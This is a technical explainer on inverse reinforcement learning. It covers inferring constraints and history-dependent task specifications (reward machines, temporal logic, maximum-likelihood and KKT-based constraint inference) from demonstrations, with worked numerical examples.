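# Learning constraints and history-dependent task specifications from demonstrations

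## Rewards, constraints and tasks that depend on history

Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring what an agent is trying to do from records of its behaviour. The agent that supplies the records, usually a person or a well-trained robot, is called the expert. Most methods return a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation and action, chosen so that the expert's behaviour earns a high total. Engineers want to learn this function because it is hard to write by hand, and because another machine can then optimise it in situations the expert never encountered.

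Some of what an expert knows is hard to express in numbers of this kind. A driver who slows down past a school is mostly treating some speeds as forbidden, rather than weighing a fine against minutes saved. A nurse who checks a patient's name before giving a drug does something different from one who checks afterward, although both have done the same two things by the end. Constraint inference tries to recover prohibitions like the driver's from demonstrations. Other methods try to recover a task specification, a rule like the nurse's that determines which whole sequences of events count as doing the job. Both kinds of method start from the same few definitions.

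### Markov decision processes and the inverse problem

A Markov decision process (MDP) has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability P(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ after action a in state s, a distribution over starting states, a reward R(s, a), and a discount factor γ ≤ 1, which makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A reward is Markovian if it depends only on the current state and action, or on the current transition. A policy π gives the probability π(a | s) of each action in each state. An agent that follows a policy produces a trajectory τ = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …) with total reward R(τ) = Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ). A demonstration is a trajectory produced by the expert.

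Reinforcement learning finds a good policy for a given reward. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from behaviour, but many rewards can explain the same behaviour. Scobee and Sastry (2019) point out in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it is consistent with any behaviour. Doubling every reward also leaves the best policy unchanged. Every method therefore has to add an assumption that selects one of the possible rewards.

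The assumption behind much of the work on constraints is the maximum-entropy model, which Ziebart and colleagues brought to inverse reinforcement learning in 2008. For an environment without chance in its transitions it reads

P(τ) = (1/Z) · exp(β R(τ)) for every feasible trajectory τ, and 0 for the rest,

where Z is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to one. The parameter β sets how rational the expert is. Suppose one route earns 10 and another earns 9. The model makes the better route e^β times as likely: equally likely at β = 0, about 2.7 times at β = 1, about 148 times at β = 5. As β grows without limit the expert becomes a perfect optimiser. Authors often leave β out of the formula, since rescaling the reward has the same effect.

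This model is useful because it treats a slightly clumsy demonstration as unlikely rather than impossible, and because any two explanations of the same data can be compared by the probability they give it. The formula must change when transitions are random. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, describe the usual replacement, causal entropy, which counts only the randomness in the agent's own choices at each step.

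### Constraints, hard and soft

A constrained MDP adds a cost c(s, a) and a budget ε. The agent solves

maximise E[Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to E[Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ ε,

where the maximum is over policies. (Liu and colleagues also add a bonus for randomness in the policy, which ties the problem to the maximum-entropy model.) The constraint is hard when ε equals the lowest cost any trajectory can have, normally zero, so that no trajectory may incur more. It is soft when ε is larger.

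Suppose the route worth 10 is a shortcut through a cell with cost 1, and the route worth 9 is a detour with no cost. With a budget of zero, the agent must always take the detour. With a budget of 0.1, it does best to take the shortcut in one run out of ten, for an average reward of 9.1. A soft constraint of this form limits the average cost over many runs but not the cost of any single run.

The standard way to solve such problems is to put a price on the cost. The price is the Lagrange multiplier λ ≥ 0, and the agent maximises

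E[Σₜ γᵗ (r(sₜ, aₜ) − λ c(sₜ, aₜ))] + λε.

The last term does not depend on the policy, so for a fixed λ this is an ordinary MDP with reward r − λc. In the example, the correct multiplier is λ = 1. Only the shortcut is optimal when λ is smaller, and only the detour when it is larger. At λ = 1 the optimal value is correct, but every mixture of the two routes is optimal, including "always take the shortcut", so the multiplier does not identify the one-in-ten mixture as the right policy.

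So a soft constraint is not quite equivalent to a reward. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, trace the difference to the independence axiom, which any goal expressible as expected reward must satisfy. It requires that mixing two options with the same third option never changes which of the two is better. Constrained goals can violate this axiom, as the two routes show. The detour is better than the shortcut because the shortcut exceeds the budget of 0.1. Suppose each route is mixed with a 95% chance of the detour. The first mixture is still the detour and earns 9. The second takes the shortcut in one run out of twenty, which is within the budget, and earns 9.05, so the mixture containing the shortcut is now better.

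Hard constraints are simpler here, because any penalty above 1 makes the agent avoid the shortcut entirely, as a prohibition would. But this makes the constraint harder to infer from demonstrations, since the agent behaves the same way under a prohibition as under any such penalty.

### A key, a door and one bit of memory

History-dependent tasks raise a separate difficulty, which a corridor of three cells can illustrate. The left cell K contains a key, the agent starts in the middle cell M, and the right cell D contains a door. The agent can step left or right. The intended reward is 1 when the agent steps into D after visiting K, and 0 when it steps into D without having visited K. *Learning Symbolic Representations for Reinforcement Learning of Non-Markovian Behavior* (2023) opens with a similar locked-door example of a task in which past states and actions matter.

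If the state is just the agent's position, the step from M into D is the same in both cases, so a Markovian reward assigns it a single value and cannot give 1 in one case and 0 in the other.

Rewarding something else instead, such as touching the key, does not solve the problem. Over an unlimited discounted horizon, an MDP with finitely many states always has an optimal policy that takes one fixed action in each state, and in M there are only two actions to choose from. An agent that always steps left from M never reaches the door, and one that always steps right never reaches the key. Whatever rewards the designer puts on positions, one of these failing policies is therefore optimal.

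Adding one bit of memory fixes this problem. Let k start at 0 and become 1 when the agent enters K, and let the state be the pair (position, k), so the three positions become at most six states. The reward is 1 for stepping from (M, 1) into D, after which the episode ends, and 0 for every other step. This reward is Markovian on the new states, and "left in (M, 0), right in (M, 1)" is an ordinary policy on them.

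The example assumes that the agent can enter D with or without the key and that only the reward depends on the key. If the lock kept out an agent without the key, position alone would not predict the next position, so the designer would need the bit just to model the agent's movement.

Bowling and colleagues give a general test for whether a Markovian reward is enough. Preferences must satisfy the standard axioms for expected utility and also be memoryless. This means that if one continuation is at least as good as another, it must remain so when any first step is added before both, and the reverse must also hold. This version of the test allows the discount to vary from step to step and to exceed 1. The corridor fails the test because walking into D is no better than staying out without the key, but becomes strictly better if the agent picks up the key first.

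If the reward does not have to be memoryless, one always exists, because the agent can be rewarded at each step by the change in the value of its whole history. Computing such a reward may require remembering everything that has happened, so the practical question is how little memory is enough.

### The same task as a formula and as a machine

Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove gave an early answer to that question in the 1990s in *Rewarding Behaviors*. Their algorithm takes a decision process whose history-dependent rewards are written in a suitable language and constructs an equivalent MDP. Most later methods also use a language for describing events over time and a procedure for turning sentences of that language into extra state.

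A labelling function produces the events by mapping each raw step to the set of named propositions that hold at that step. In the corridor, it gives {key} on entering K, {door} on entering D and the empty set in M. The path M, K, M, D becomes the trace ∅, {key}, ∅, {door}.

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a language for statements about such traces. It adds operators for time to the usual "and", "or" and "not": F φ means that φ holds eventually, G φ that it holds always, and φ U ψ that φ holds until ψ does, with ψ certain to come. The task of the corridor is

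F (key ∧ F door),

or "eventually the key, and from then on eventually the door". This formula tolerates an early, pointless visit to the door. If such a visit should count as failure, the formula is (¬door U key) ∧ F door. A demonstration that goes straight to the key and then to the door satisfies both, so no number of such demonstrations can settle which one the expert had in mind. Demonstrations also end, and authors therefore often use a version of the logic for finite traces, whose formulas translate into finite automata.

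A finite automaton has a fixed set of states and moves between them as events arrive. A reward machine, a device that Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced in 2018, is a finite automaton that also emits a reward on each transition. The machine for the more tolerant formula has three states:

| Machine state | Event | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| no key yet | key | key held | 0 |
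| no key yet | anything else | no key yet | 0 |
| key held | door | done | 1 |
| key held | anything else | key held | 0 |

On the trace ∅, {key}, ∅, {door}, the machine stays in "no key yet", moves to "key held", stays there, and then moves to "done" with a reward of 1. On the trace ∅, {door}, it stays in "no key yet" and gives no reward. The stricter formula needs a fourth state, "failed". The machine enters this state if the door comes before the key, and it never leaves.

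The two unfinished states are the two values of the bit k. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, use a task with the same structure on a 12 × 9 grid, where the agent must visit a coffee machine and then an office. They state that, in general, the reward is Markovian over pairs of environment state and machine state, so standard algorithms such as Q-learning apply.

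According to *Reward Machines* (2020), by Toro Icarte and colleagues, a reward machine with one state can express any Markovian reward, and one with more states can express any reward that depends on history only through a finite set of regular expressions (patterns that a finite automaton can recognise). A reward machine cannot express a reward that depends on an unlimited count of visits to some cell, because it has only finitely many states to count with.

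Noise in either rewards or event detection causes problems for reward machines. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) points out that a classical reward machine emits fixed numbers and so cannot represent a reward that varies at random. Parac and colleagues warn that mistakes in detecting events lead to learning the wrong machine.

Reward machines can also become too large. *FORM* (Ardon, Parac and colleagues, 2025) uses a grid where the agent must visit all the yellow checkpoints in any order, then any blue one, then the goal. An ordinary reward machine can't refer to "all the yellow checkpoints", so it has to spell out the possible orders. With n yellow checkpoints, it must track which ones the agent has already visited, and there are 2ⁿ combinations. *FORM* instead labels transitions with first-order logic, which can refer to every object of a colour at once.

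### What no Markovian reward on the given states can express

A Markovian reward can fail to capture the behaviour a designer wants even when the state is perfectly good for predicting the environment, so the corridor's problem need not come from a badly chosen state. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved this in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. In one version of their result, a task is a set of acceptable policies, each taking one fixed action per state. A Markovian reward captures the task if every acceptable policy is optimal from the start state and every other policy is worse. For some environments and some sets, no such reward exists. The same holds when the task is an ordering over policies or over trajectories.

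Their main example has two states and two actions. The acceptable policies are the two that take different actions in the two states, either a₁ in the first and a₂ in the second or the other way round. For both policies to be optimal, both actions must be optimal in each state, which makes the unacceptable policies "always a₁" and "always a₂" optimal too. A Markovian reward cannot make the merit of an action in one state depend on what the agent does in the other. Abel and colleagues add that changing the transition probabilities or the discount factor does not let a Markovian reward express this task.

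Larger tasks have the same problem. One is "always move in the same direction", with any of the four directions acceptable, on a grid whose states are coordinates. Another is going all the way round the grid either clockwise or anticlockwise, the example in DeepMind (2021), a plain-language account of the same work.

The failures also occur outside contrived cases. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies per setting, mostly in environments with four states and three actions, and checked each set with a linear program that finds a suitable reward whenever one exists. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward, and the share that had one fell as the policies within a set became less alike. They caution that such trends may be specific to the environments they chose.

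Enlarging the state removes some of these failures. Bowling and colleagues report that Abel and others showed in 2022 how a simple construction of new states resolves the two-state example. Extra state could help because, if the state records which action the agent took in the first state, the reward can be higher for taking the other action in the second.

Enlarging the state does not resolve a second counterexample, in which the acceptable policy differs from an unacceptable one only in a state that the agent never reaches, so both produce identical trajectories. Bowling and colleagues do not count such preferences as goals. Excluding them loses little for inference from demonstrations, since no demonstration could distinguish the two policies.

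The theorem therefore shows only that a single Markovian reward, on a set of states fixed in advance, cannot express some tasks. Adding memory or a second reward can overcome this limit. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, showed that several Markovian rewards used together can characterise every non-degenerate set of deterministic policies. However, Bowling and colleagues note that the resulting preferences break at least one of their axioms, as the constrained preferences between shortcut and detour did.

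### Why constraint inference usually takes the reward as known

Suppose an observer sees the expert take the detour every time but knows neither the reward nor the constraint. The cell on the shortcut may be off limits, the expert may be free to cross it but dislike doing so by more than the one unit it would gain, or the shortcut may never have been worth 10 to this expert. Any of these would explain the detour. According to Liu and colleagues, different pairs of reward and constraint can account for the same demonstrations, which is why most algorithms for inverse constrained reinforcement learning assume that the reward is known and infer only the constraint.

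Whether a learner infers a penalty or a prohibition matters when the setting changes. In an example from their survey, with numbers added here, a learner explains the detour by a penalty of 1.5 on the shortcut's cell. The shortcut is then worth 8.5 and the detour 9, so the learner's agent takes the detour, as the expert did. In a new setting where the detour is worth only 8, the penalised shortcut is still worth 8.5, so the agent takes it. An agent that had learned a prohibition would still take the detour. Which agent is right depends on what the expert had in mind, and that cannot be determined from the original demonstrations. Even when the reward is known, preferring the prohibition requires the further assumption that the expert was obeying a rule rather than weighing a penalty.

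The known reward is called the nominal reward. According to Scobee and Sastry, it can be generic, such as "reach the goal as fast as possible", or it can be learned by ordinary inverse reinforcement learning from demonstrations that predate the constraint. In one of their experiments, people first walk through an empty space, and the reward is learned from those walks. They then walk through the space again with an obstacle in the way.

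Holding the reward fixed helps because a learner can then infer constraints from the reward an expert gives up. If a shortcut is worth 10 and the expert keeps taking a route worth 9, something is preventing it from taking the shortcut. But if the nominal reward leaves out something the expert values, the learner can infer a constraint that doesn't exist. For example, an expert who takes a longer route for the view will appear to be avoiding a forbidden cell.

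Even when the reward is known, demonstrations do not fully determine the constraint. Liu and colleagues draw three different forbidden regions that each explain the same path, and the trivial answer of forbidding everything the expert did not visit always fits. Methods therefore add a preference for small constraints. With the maximum-entropy model, they can use the known reward to predict where an unconstrained expert would go. The earliest of the algorithms looks for cells that such an expert would be likely to visit but that no demonstration enters.

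## Finding forbidden cells in a grid by maximum likelihood

Scobee and Sastry posted this algorithm in 2019 and presented it in 2020 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. By their account, Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018) had already used the same clue. They sampled trajectories that would have earned more reward than the demonstrated ones, and reasoned that a constraint must lie somewhere along these trajectories, or the expert would have taken them. This leaves many possible constraints and no clear way to choose between them. Scobee and Sastry rank them by how probable each one makes the demonstrations.

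### What counts as a constraint

The method starts from a nominal MDP, which contains the states, actions, transitions and nominal reward but not the unknown constraint. Scobee and Sastry give the example of a generic model of cars, with speeds up to 500 km/h and accelerations up to 12 m/s². For one particular car on one particular road, a speed limit may rule out speeds above 100 km/h, and a weak engine may rule out accelerations above 4 m/s². Scobee and Sastry count both limits as constraints. Recorded trips would look the same either way, so the method cannot distinguish a rule the driver obeys from something the car cannot do.

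A constraint C is a set of state-action pairs. A state constraint contains every pair with a given state, such as one cell of a grid. An action constraint contains every pair with a given action, such as moving diagonally up and left. A feature constraint contains every pair that produces a given feature, such as contact with a wet floor.

To impose C, the learner deletes the forbidden actions from each state. A state constraint removes every action available in that state, so the learner also deletes every action leading into it, to keep the agent from getting stuck there. If this leaves a neighbouring state with no actions, the learner deletes the actions leading into that neighbour too, and so on until nothing changes. For example, banning the last cell of a one-way corridor makes the whole corridor unreachable from outside.

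### Why the best constraint removes the most probability

Suppose that every constraint is equally plausible before the learner sees any data. The most probable constraint is then the one that gives the data the highest likelihood. For N independent demonstrations τ₁, …, τ_N, the maximum-entropy model gives

P(demonstrations | C) = exp(R(τ₁)) · … · exp(R(τ_N)) / Z(C)^N

if C permits all of them, and 0 if it forbids even one. Z(C) is the sum of exp(R(τ)) over all the trajectories that C still permits.

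The learner knows the demonstrations and the reward, so the numerator is the same for every C and only Z(C) varies. As *Discretizing Dynamics for Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference* (2021) states, the best feasible constraint set is the one with the smallest Z.

Let m be the probability that the nominal model assigns to the trajectories that C removes. Removing them leaves Z(C) = (1 − m) · Z(no constraint), so the constraint multiplies the likelihood of the data by 1/(1 − m)^N. The best constraint is therefore the one that removes the most probability from the nominal model without removing any demonstration.

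Suppose there are three routes to a goal. The short route has reward −1, the middle route −2 and the long route −3, and each passes through a cell that the others do not. The expert takes the middle route in all ten demonstrations.

| Banned routes | Z | Probability of the middle route | Probability of all ten demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.553 | 0.245 | 0.0000008 |
| short | 0.185 | 0.731 | 0.044 |
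| short and long | 0.135 | 1 | 1 |

Banning the short route multiplies the likelihood of the data by about 57,000. This is strong evidence for the ban, because an unconstrained expert would take the short route two times out of three. Banning the long route as well multiplies the likelihood by only a further 23, because an expert who was free to take that route would seldom do so. The likelihood rises with a ban on anything that the model gives some probability and that no demonstration contains. A learner that maximizes likelihood alone will therefore reach the trivial answer of forbidding everything the expert didn't do.

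### Adding constraints one at a time

Scobee and Sastry limit this by considering only minimal constraints, each banning a single state, action or feature, and by stopping when the gains from adding more become small.

In each round, the learner computes, for every candidate, the share of trajectories that would touch it at least once under the current model. A similar standard algorithm by Ziebart and colleagues computes the expected number of visits, so it counts a trajectory twice if it crosses a cell twice. Scobee and Sastry modify it to track which trajectories have already touched each candidate. Among the candidates that no demonstration touches, the learner then bans the one with the largest share, recomputes the model and repeats.

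Choosing a few sets that together cover as much as possible is called the maximum coverage problem. Here, each constraint covers the trajectories it removes. The problem is NP-hard, so no known method always finds the best combination and stays fast as the problem grows. The greedy approach is fast but can miss the best combination.

For example, suppose the demonstrated route has probability 0.1, and four other routes A, B, C and D have probabilities 0.2, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.2. One cell lies on both B and C, another on A and B, and another on C and D. The greedy learner first bans the cell on B and C, which removes a probability of 0.5. Its next ban can remove only 0.2 more, for a total of 0.7. Banning the other two cells would have removed 0.9.

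Scobee and Sastry prove that after i rounds, the greedy learner has removed at least a fraction 1 − ((i − 1)/i)^i of the probability that the best set of i constraints would remove. This bound is 75% after two rounds and always more than 63%. It covers only the amount of probability removed, and even the constraints that remove the most may be false.

The learner stops adding constraints when the next one would reduce the Kullback–Leibler divergence by no more than a chosen threshold. This divergence measures how far the model's distribution over trajectories is from the distribution in the demonstrations. Scobee and Sastry prefer it to the likelihood because it does not depend on the number of demonstrations.

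Adding a constraint that removes probability m from the current maximum-entropy model reduces the divergence by −log(1 − m), which is the gain in log-likelihood per demonstration. Under the paper's threshold of 0.1, a constraint therefore qualifies if it removes more than about 9.5% of the remaining probability.

With this threshold, the learner still bans the long route in the example. Banning the short route reduces the divergence by 1.09, and banning the long route reduces it by another 0.31. The learner would stop after banning the short route only if the threshold were between 0.31 and 1.09.

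Another drawback of the rule is that it ignores the number of demonstrations. If only the short route is off limits, an expert takes the middle route in a single demonstration 73% of the time, so one such demonstration is very weak evidence about whether the long route is banned too. Ten in a row would happen only 4.4% of the time, which is moderate evidence for a ban. The rule bans the long route in both cases, because divergence falls by 0.31 either way.

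### A simulated grid and a walk around an obstacle

Scobee and Sastry first tested the algorithm on a 9 × 9 grid. The agent has to travel from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right, can step in eight directions, and receives a reward of minus the distance travelled. Actions taken in certain cells also produce one of two features, called green and blue. The learner received 100 demonstrations from a simulated expert that obeyed hidden constraints.

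The learner chose a feature constraint first, then an action constraint and then four state constraints, and all six were correct. However, it did not find every constraint. For example, it missed a ban on moving diagonally up and left, because an agent heading for the bottom-right corner would almost never make that move anyway.

They then varied the number of demonstrations and the threshold, averaging over ten fresh samples for each setting. The false positive rate, which is the share of inferred constraints that were not real, fell with more demonstrations and rose with lower thresholds. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the learner's model fitted the demonstrations very closely, but many of its constraints were false.

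The threshold was set to 0.1 because this value gave few false positives while still fitting the data well. Choosing it this way required knowing the true constraints so that the errors could be counted, which is impossible for someone who has only recordings of behaviour. The false positive rate also does not count real constraints that the learner misses, so a learner that made one correct guess and stopped would get a perfect score.

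The second experiment used recordings of 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle to a fixed goal. Scobee and Sastry divided the floor into one-foot-square cells and considered only state constraints. They kept the threshold at 0.1 and used the nominal reward learned from the earlier walks without the obstacle.

The learner correctly inferred an obstacle in the middle of the floor. It marked only some of the obstacle's cells, but those were enough to make visits to the rest unlikely. It also marked three cells where there was no obstacle.

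These three false constraints improved the model's fit to the walks. Scobee's dissertation, *Approaches to Safety in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020), compares the walks with the model's predictions under the true obstacle and under the inferred constraints. The inferred constraints fit better because they moved more of the predicted traffic to the left of the obstacle, where people actually walked. Scobee concludes that the algorithm was maximising likelihood as intended but that some unmodelled bias had probably influenced the walkers. This learner can only add constraints to its model, so it will represent a habit of passing on the left as forbidden floor on the right.

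### Wrong rewards and broken rules

The walkers' bias is an example of an error caused by a wrong nominal reward, and the three routes show how large such an error can be. Suppose the expert likes the middle route and values it at 1 instead of −2. With no constraint, the expert would take the middle route 87% of the time, and would take it all ten times in about one of every four sets of ten trips. A learner that assumes a reward of −2 would still treat those ten demonstrations as 57,000-to-1 evidence that the short route is forbidden.

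The number of constraints the learner infers can also depend on the scale of the reward, or equivalently on the rationality parameter β. With β = 1, the learner bans the long route. With β = 3, an expert who cannot take the short route would take the long one less than 5% of the time, so the learner would stop before banning it. When the reward is generic, such as negative distance, someone has to choose β.

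A single violation can make the learner miss constraints. If an eleventh demonstration takes the short route, a ban on that route gives the data a likelihood of zero, so the learner cannot choose it. A ban on the long route would remove 9.0% of the probability, just short of the 9.5% needed to pass the threshold. The learner therefore goes from two bans to none.

Scobee and Sastry explicitly assume that someone has already discarded the demonstrations that broke the rules, and they leave handling occasional violations to future work. Soft and Bayesian methods later relaxed this assumption.

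### When actions have random results

The derivation also assumes that the agent can choose its whole trajectory, which is true only if each action has a certain result. Suppose the agent can choose either a safe action with a reward of 0 or a gamble with a reward of 2 or −2, each equally likely. Both options have an average reward of 0, so a noisy expert with no other preference should choose each half the time.

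A simple way to extend the maximum-entropy model is to weight each trajectory by exp(reward) times the probability of its random events. The safe option then has weight 1, and the gamble has weight ½e² + ½e⁻² ≈ 3.76, so the model predicts that the expert gambles 79% of the time. The model treats the expert as partly able to choose random outcomes, which exaggerates the evidence for constraints. If the expert declines the gamble ten times, a ban on gambling multiplies the likelihood of the data by about six million under this model, compared with 1,024 under a model that predicts gambling half the time.

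The usual remedy is causal entropy, which leaves out the randomness of the environment's transitions. It also conditions each choice only on what the agent knows at that moment (*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2022).

McPherson, Stocking and Sastry (2021), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations*, rebuilt the method on this basis. Working backward from the end of the task, their algorithm computes

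Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[V(s′)] and V(s) = log Σₐ exp(Q(s, a)),

where the sum includes only permitted actions. The expert then chooses action a with probability exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)). In the gamble, both options have Q = 0, so the model gives each a probability of one half.

The value V at the starting state takes over the role of log Z. To compare a candidate constraint with the current model, the algorithm computes the ratio

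F = exp(V with the candidate − V without it)

at the start, and it adds the candidate with the lowest F that still permits every demonstration. If transitions are deterministic, F equals 1 − m, so the method reduces to the original one. It needs only a backward pass where Scobee and Sastry used a backward and a forward one, and its running time grows with the size of the problem at the same rate.

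If every step can randomly go astray, an agent next to a forbidden cell always runs some risk of landing in it. McPherson and colleagues therefore use chance constraints, which permit an action only if its probability of leading into a forbidden cell x is at most ψ(x). Setting ψ(x) to 0 bans the cell absolutely, and setting it to 1 removes the constraint.

A lower ψ(x) always removes at least as much probability as a higher one, so maximum likelihood selects the lowest value that still permits the demonstrations. This value is the greatest risk of entering x that the expert took in any demonstration. The method also sets a floor so that every neighbouring cell keeps at least one action. The estimate may be lower than the risk the expert was willing to take. For example, an expert who never had a reason to go near x will appear very cautious.

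They tested the algorithm on 100 simulated demonstrations in a grid with eight directions of movement. Each step had a 0.1 probability of going in one of the other seven directions, and ψ was 0.25 for the true constraints and for every candidate. A step aimed at a forbidden cell enters it with probability 0.9, while a step aimed elsewhere slips into it with probability about 0.014. Any ψ between these two numbers forbids the same steps, those aimed at the cell. The experiment therefore tested whether the algorithm could find the right cells, but not whether it could learn the expert's tolerance for risk.

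The first five constraints it added were real, and the sixth was a false one at the edge of the area the demonstrations covered. McPherson (2022), in *Towards Mutual Understanding between Mortals and Machines in Motion for Safety*, gives the ratio F as 0.29 for the first constraint and 0.96 for the false one. The first constraint was a cell on the direct path to the goal, and its F means that an unconstrained agent would have avoided the cell only 29% of the time. Scobee and Sastry's threshold of 0.1, which requires F to be below about 0.905, would have rejected the false constraint.

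The method missed three real constraints in the upper half of the grid, because an agent with this goal would rarely go there even without them. McPherson points out that such constraints could matter if the robot later gets a different task, although demonstrations of that task would help reveal them.

Causal entropy still assumes that the expert cares only about expected reward. McPherson and colleagues suggest that models of human attitudes to risk might describe people better. A person who dislikes risk might decline the gamble ten times even if no rule forbids it, and under the corrected model, those ten refusals would still be 1,024-to-1 evidence for a ban.

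Both versions of the algorithm also need a finite list of states and known transition probabilities. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference on Continuous State Spaces* avoids the finite list by training a neural network to approximate the maximum-entropy distribution and sampling trajectories from it to estimate how often each candidate constraint would be violated. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) starts from the greedy algorithm but learns a neural constraint function from samples, so it needs neither the list nor the probabilities.

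## Reading constraints from the optimality conditions of robot trajectories

A robot arm has infinitely many states because its joints can take any angle, but engineers often know the equations that govern how it moves. Control theorists use those equations to infer constraints. They assume that a demonstration solves an optimisation problem with one unknown constraint, and look for the constraint that would make the demonstration optimal. By convention they minimise a cost, which is the reward with its sign reversed.

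### Cheaper trajectories must break a rule

Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, assume that the learner knows the cost, the limits on the controls, the start and goal of each demonstration, and the dynamics (the rule that gives the next state from the current state and action). Any trajectory that meets these known conditions but costs less than the demonstration must then contain at least one forbidden state.

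The learner finds such trajectories by hit-and-run sampling. It starts from one trajectory with a lower objective value than the demonstration, then repeatedly picks a random direction in which to change it and moves a random distance in that direction, keeping the trajectory feasible and its objective value below the demonstration's.

It then divides the space into cells and gives each cell z a variable O(z), which is 1 if the cell is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. Each trajectory adds one condition:

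Σ O(z) = 0 over the cells that a demonstration visits,

Σ O(z) ≥ 1 over the cells that a cheaper trajectory visits.

An integer program (an optimisation problem over whole numbers) searches for values that satisfy every condition. Suppose a trajectory that meets the robot's objective better than the demonstration visits cells 3, 7 and 8. This shows only that at least one of the three is unsafe. If demonstrations visit cells 3 and 8, those cells are safe, so cell 7 must be unsafe.

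Any of the many points on a long unsafe trajectory could be the one that violates the constraint, so the learner also varies short pieces of a demonstration and holds the rest fixed. If moving a single point lowers the objective value, the point's new position must be unsafe. *Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2019) uses the same method for constraints described by parameters instead of cells.

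On a 5 × 5 grid with a U-shaped obstacle, there are about 34 million possible unsafe sets. Four demonstrations alone narrow these to 256, and adding the lower-cost trajectories narrows them to 3. Two cells remain uncertain because no lower-cost trajectory crosses only one of them. Chou and colleagues therefore call a cell guaranteed unsafe only if it is unsafe in every solution. To test a cell, the learner constrains it to be safe and checks whether the program still has a solution.

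Even with unlimited demonstrations, this method can identify only the outer edge of an obstacle. To prove that one point is unsafe, the learner must know that the points just before and after it are safe, so the point must lie within one time step of the safe region. What the learner can infer also depends on what the expert minimises. If the expert minimises distance, a straight demonstration has no shorter alternative, so the learner can't infer anything about what lies beside it.

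Human demonstrations add another difficulty, since the person may have missed a safe trajectory with a lower cost. For drivers in a simulator, Chou and colleagues treated trajectories with less than 90% of the demonstration's cost as certainly unsafe, and lowered the probability of being unsafe to zero as the cost approached 100%. This was their least accurate experiment.

### The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions

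A grid becomes unmanageable when a constraint involves many variables, and sampling is hard when the dynamics are complicated. Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020), in *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty*, avoid both by checking whether any small change to the demonstration would improve it. They do this with the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which are standard equations and inequalities for the solution of a constrained optimisation problem.

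Let g(s, a; θ) ≤ 0 mean that a state and action are permitted. The learner knows the form of g but not its parameters θ, which might be the edges of a box. Let s′ = f(s, a) be the dynamics. The Lagrangian combines the reward with a price for each condition at each time step:

L = −Σₜ r(sₜ, aₜ) + Σₜ λₜ g(sₜ, aₜ; θ) + Σₜ νₜ · (sₜ₊₁ − f(sₜ, aₜ)).

Here λₜ and νₜ are Lagrange multipliers for the constraint and the dynamics. A demonstration that is at least a local optimum satisfies four conditions:

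- Primal feasibility: g ≤ 0 and sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ) at every step. The expert obeys the constraint and the laws of motion.
- Dual feasibility: λₜ ≥ 0. A constraint can hold the expert back from more reward but cannot pull it toward less.
- Complementary slackness: λₜ g(sₜ, aₜ; θ) = 0. A constraint has a price only at moments when the expert is right at its edge.
- Stationarity: the derivative of L with respect to every state and action is zero. Any reward that a small change would gain is exactly offset by the price of breaking a condition.

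*Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) builds on the same four conditions.

Suppose an expert can choose any point x on a line and earns −(x − 10)², so that x = 10 would be best. A wall at an unknown position θ blocks everything beyond it, which gives g = x − θ. The expert stops at 6. The Lagrangian is

L = (x − 10)² + λ(x − θ),

and stationarity requires 2(6 − 10) + λ = 0, so λ = 8. Since the multiplier is positive, complementary slackness requires 6 − θ = 0, which puts the wall at 6. The value 8 is the rate at which the reward would start to rise if the wall moved back.

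If the expert had stopped at 10, the multiplier would be zero, and the learner could infer only that the wall is at 10 or beyond. A stop at 12 would require a negative multiplier, λ = −4, so no wall of this kind could explain it.

This inference depends largely on the assumed form of the constraint. A thin barrier at 6 with open ground behind it would satisfy the same conditions, because they compare the demonstration only with nearby trajectories. Chou and colleagues give a two-dimensional example in which a line with no area is enough to explain the demonstrations, so the KKT method cannot guarantee that any part of the obstacle is unsafe. The 2018 method can provide such a guarantee because it assumes that the expert found the best route overall.

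That stronger assumption is risky when people give the demonstrations. If a driver goes round the longer side of a block out of habit, the 2018 method will infer that something blocks the shorter side. The KKT method won't, because no small change turns one route into the other.

### Solving for the constraint

To find θ, the learner looks for parameters and multipliers that satisfy the conditions for every demonstration at once. Complementary slackness is awkward because it multiplies two unknowns, λ and g. But a product is zero only if one of its factors is zero, so a variable z that can be only 0 or 1 can choose between them:

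λ ≤ M z and −g ≤ M(1 − z),

where M is a large number. If z = 0, the multiplier must be zero. If z = 1, the expert must be at the edge of the constraint. In the wall example, λ = 8 forces z = 1, and that forces θ = 6.

A box-shaped obstacle needs more such variables, because the expert can avoid it by staying to the left, right, above or below. If only the positions of the box's sides are unknown, the remaining conditions are linear and the problem is a mixed-integer linear program, for which standard solvers exist. For some other shapes, such as an ellipse with unknown proportions, the learner must loosen the conditions to keep them linear. It can still test whether a particular point is safe, but it can't recover θ.

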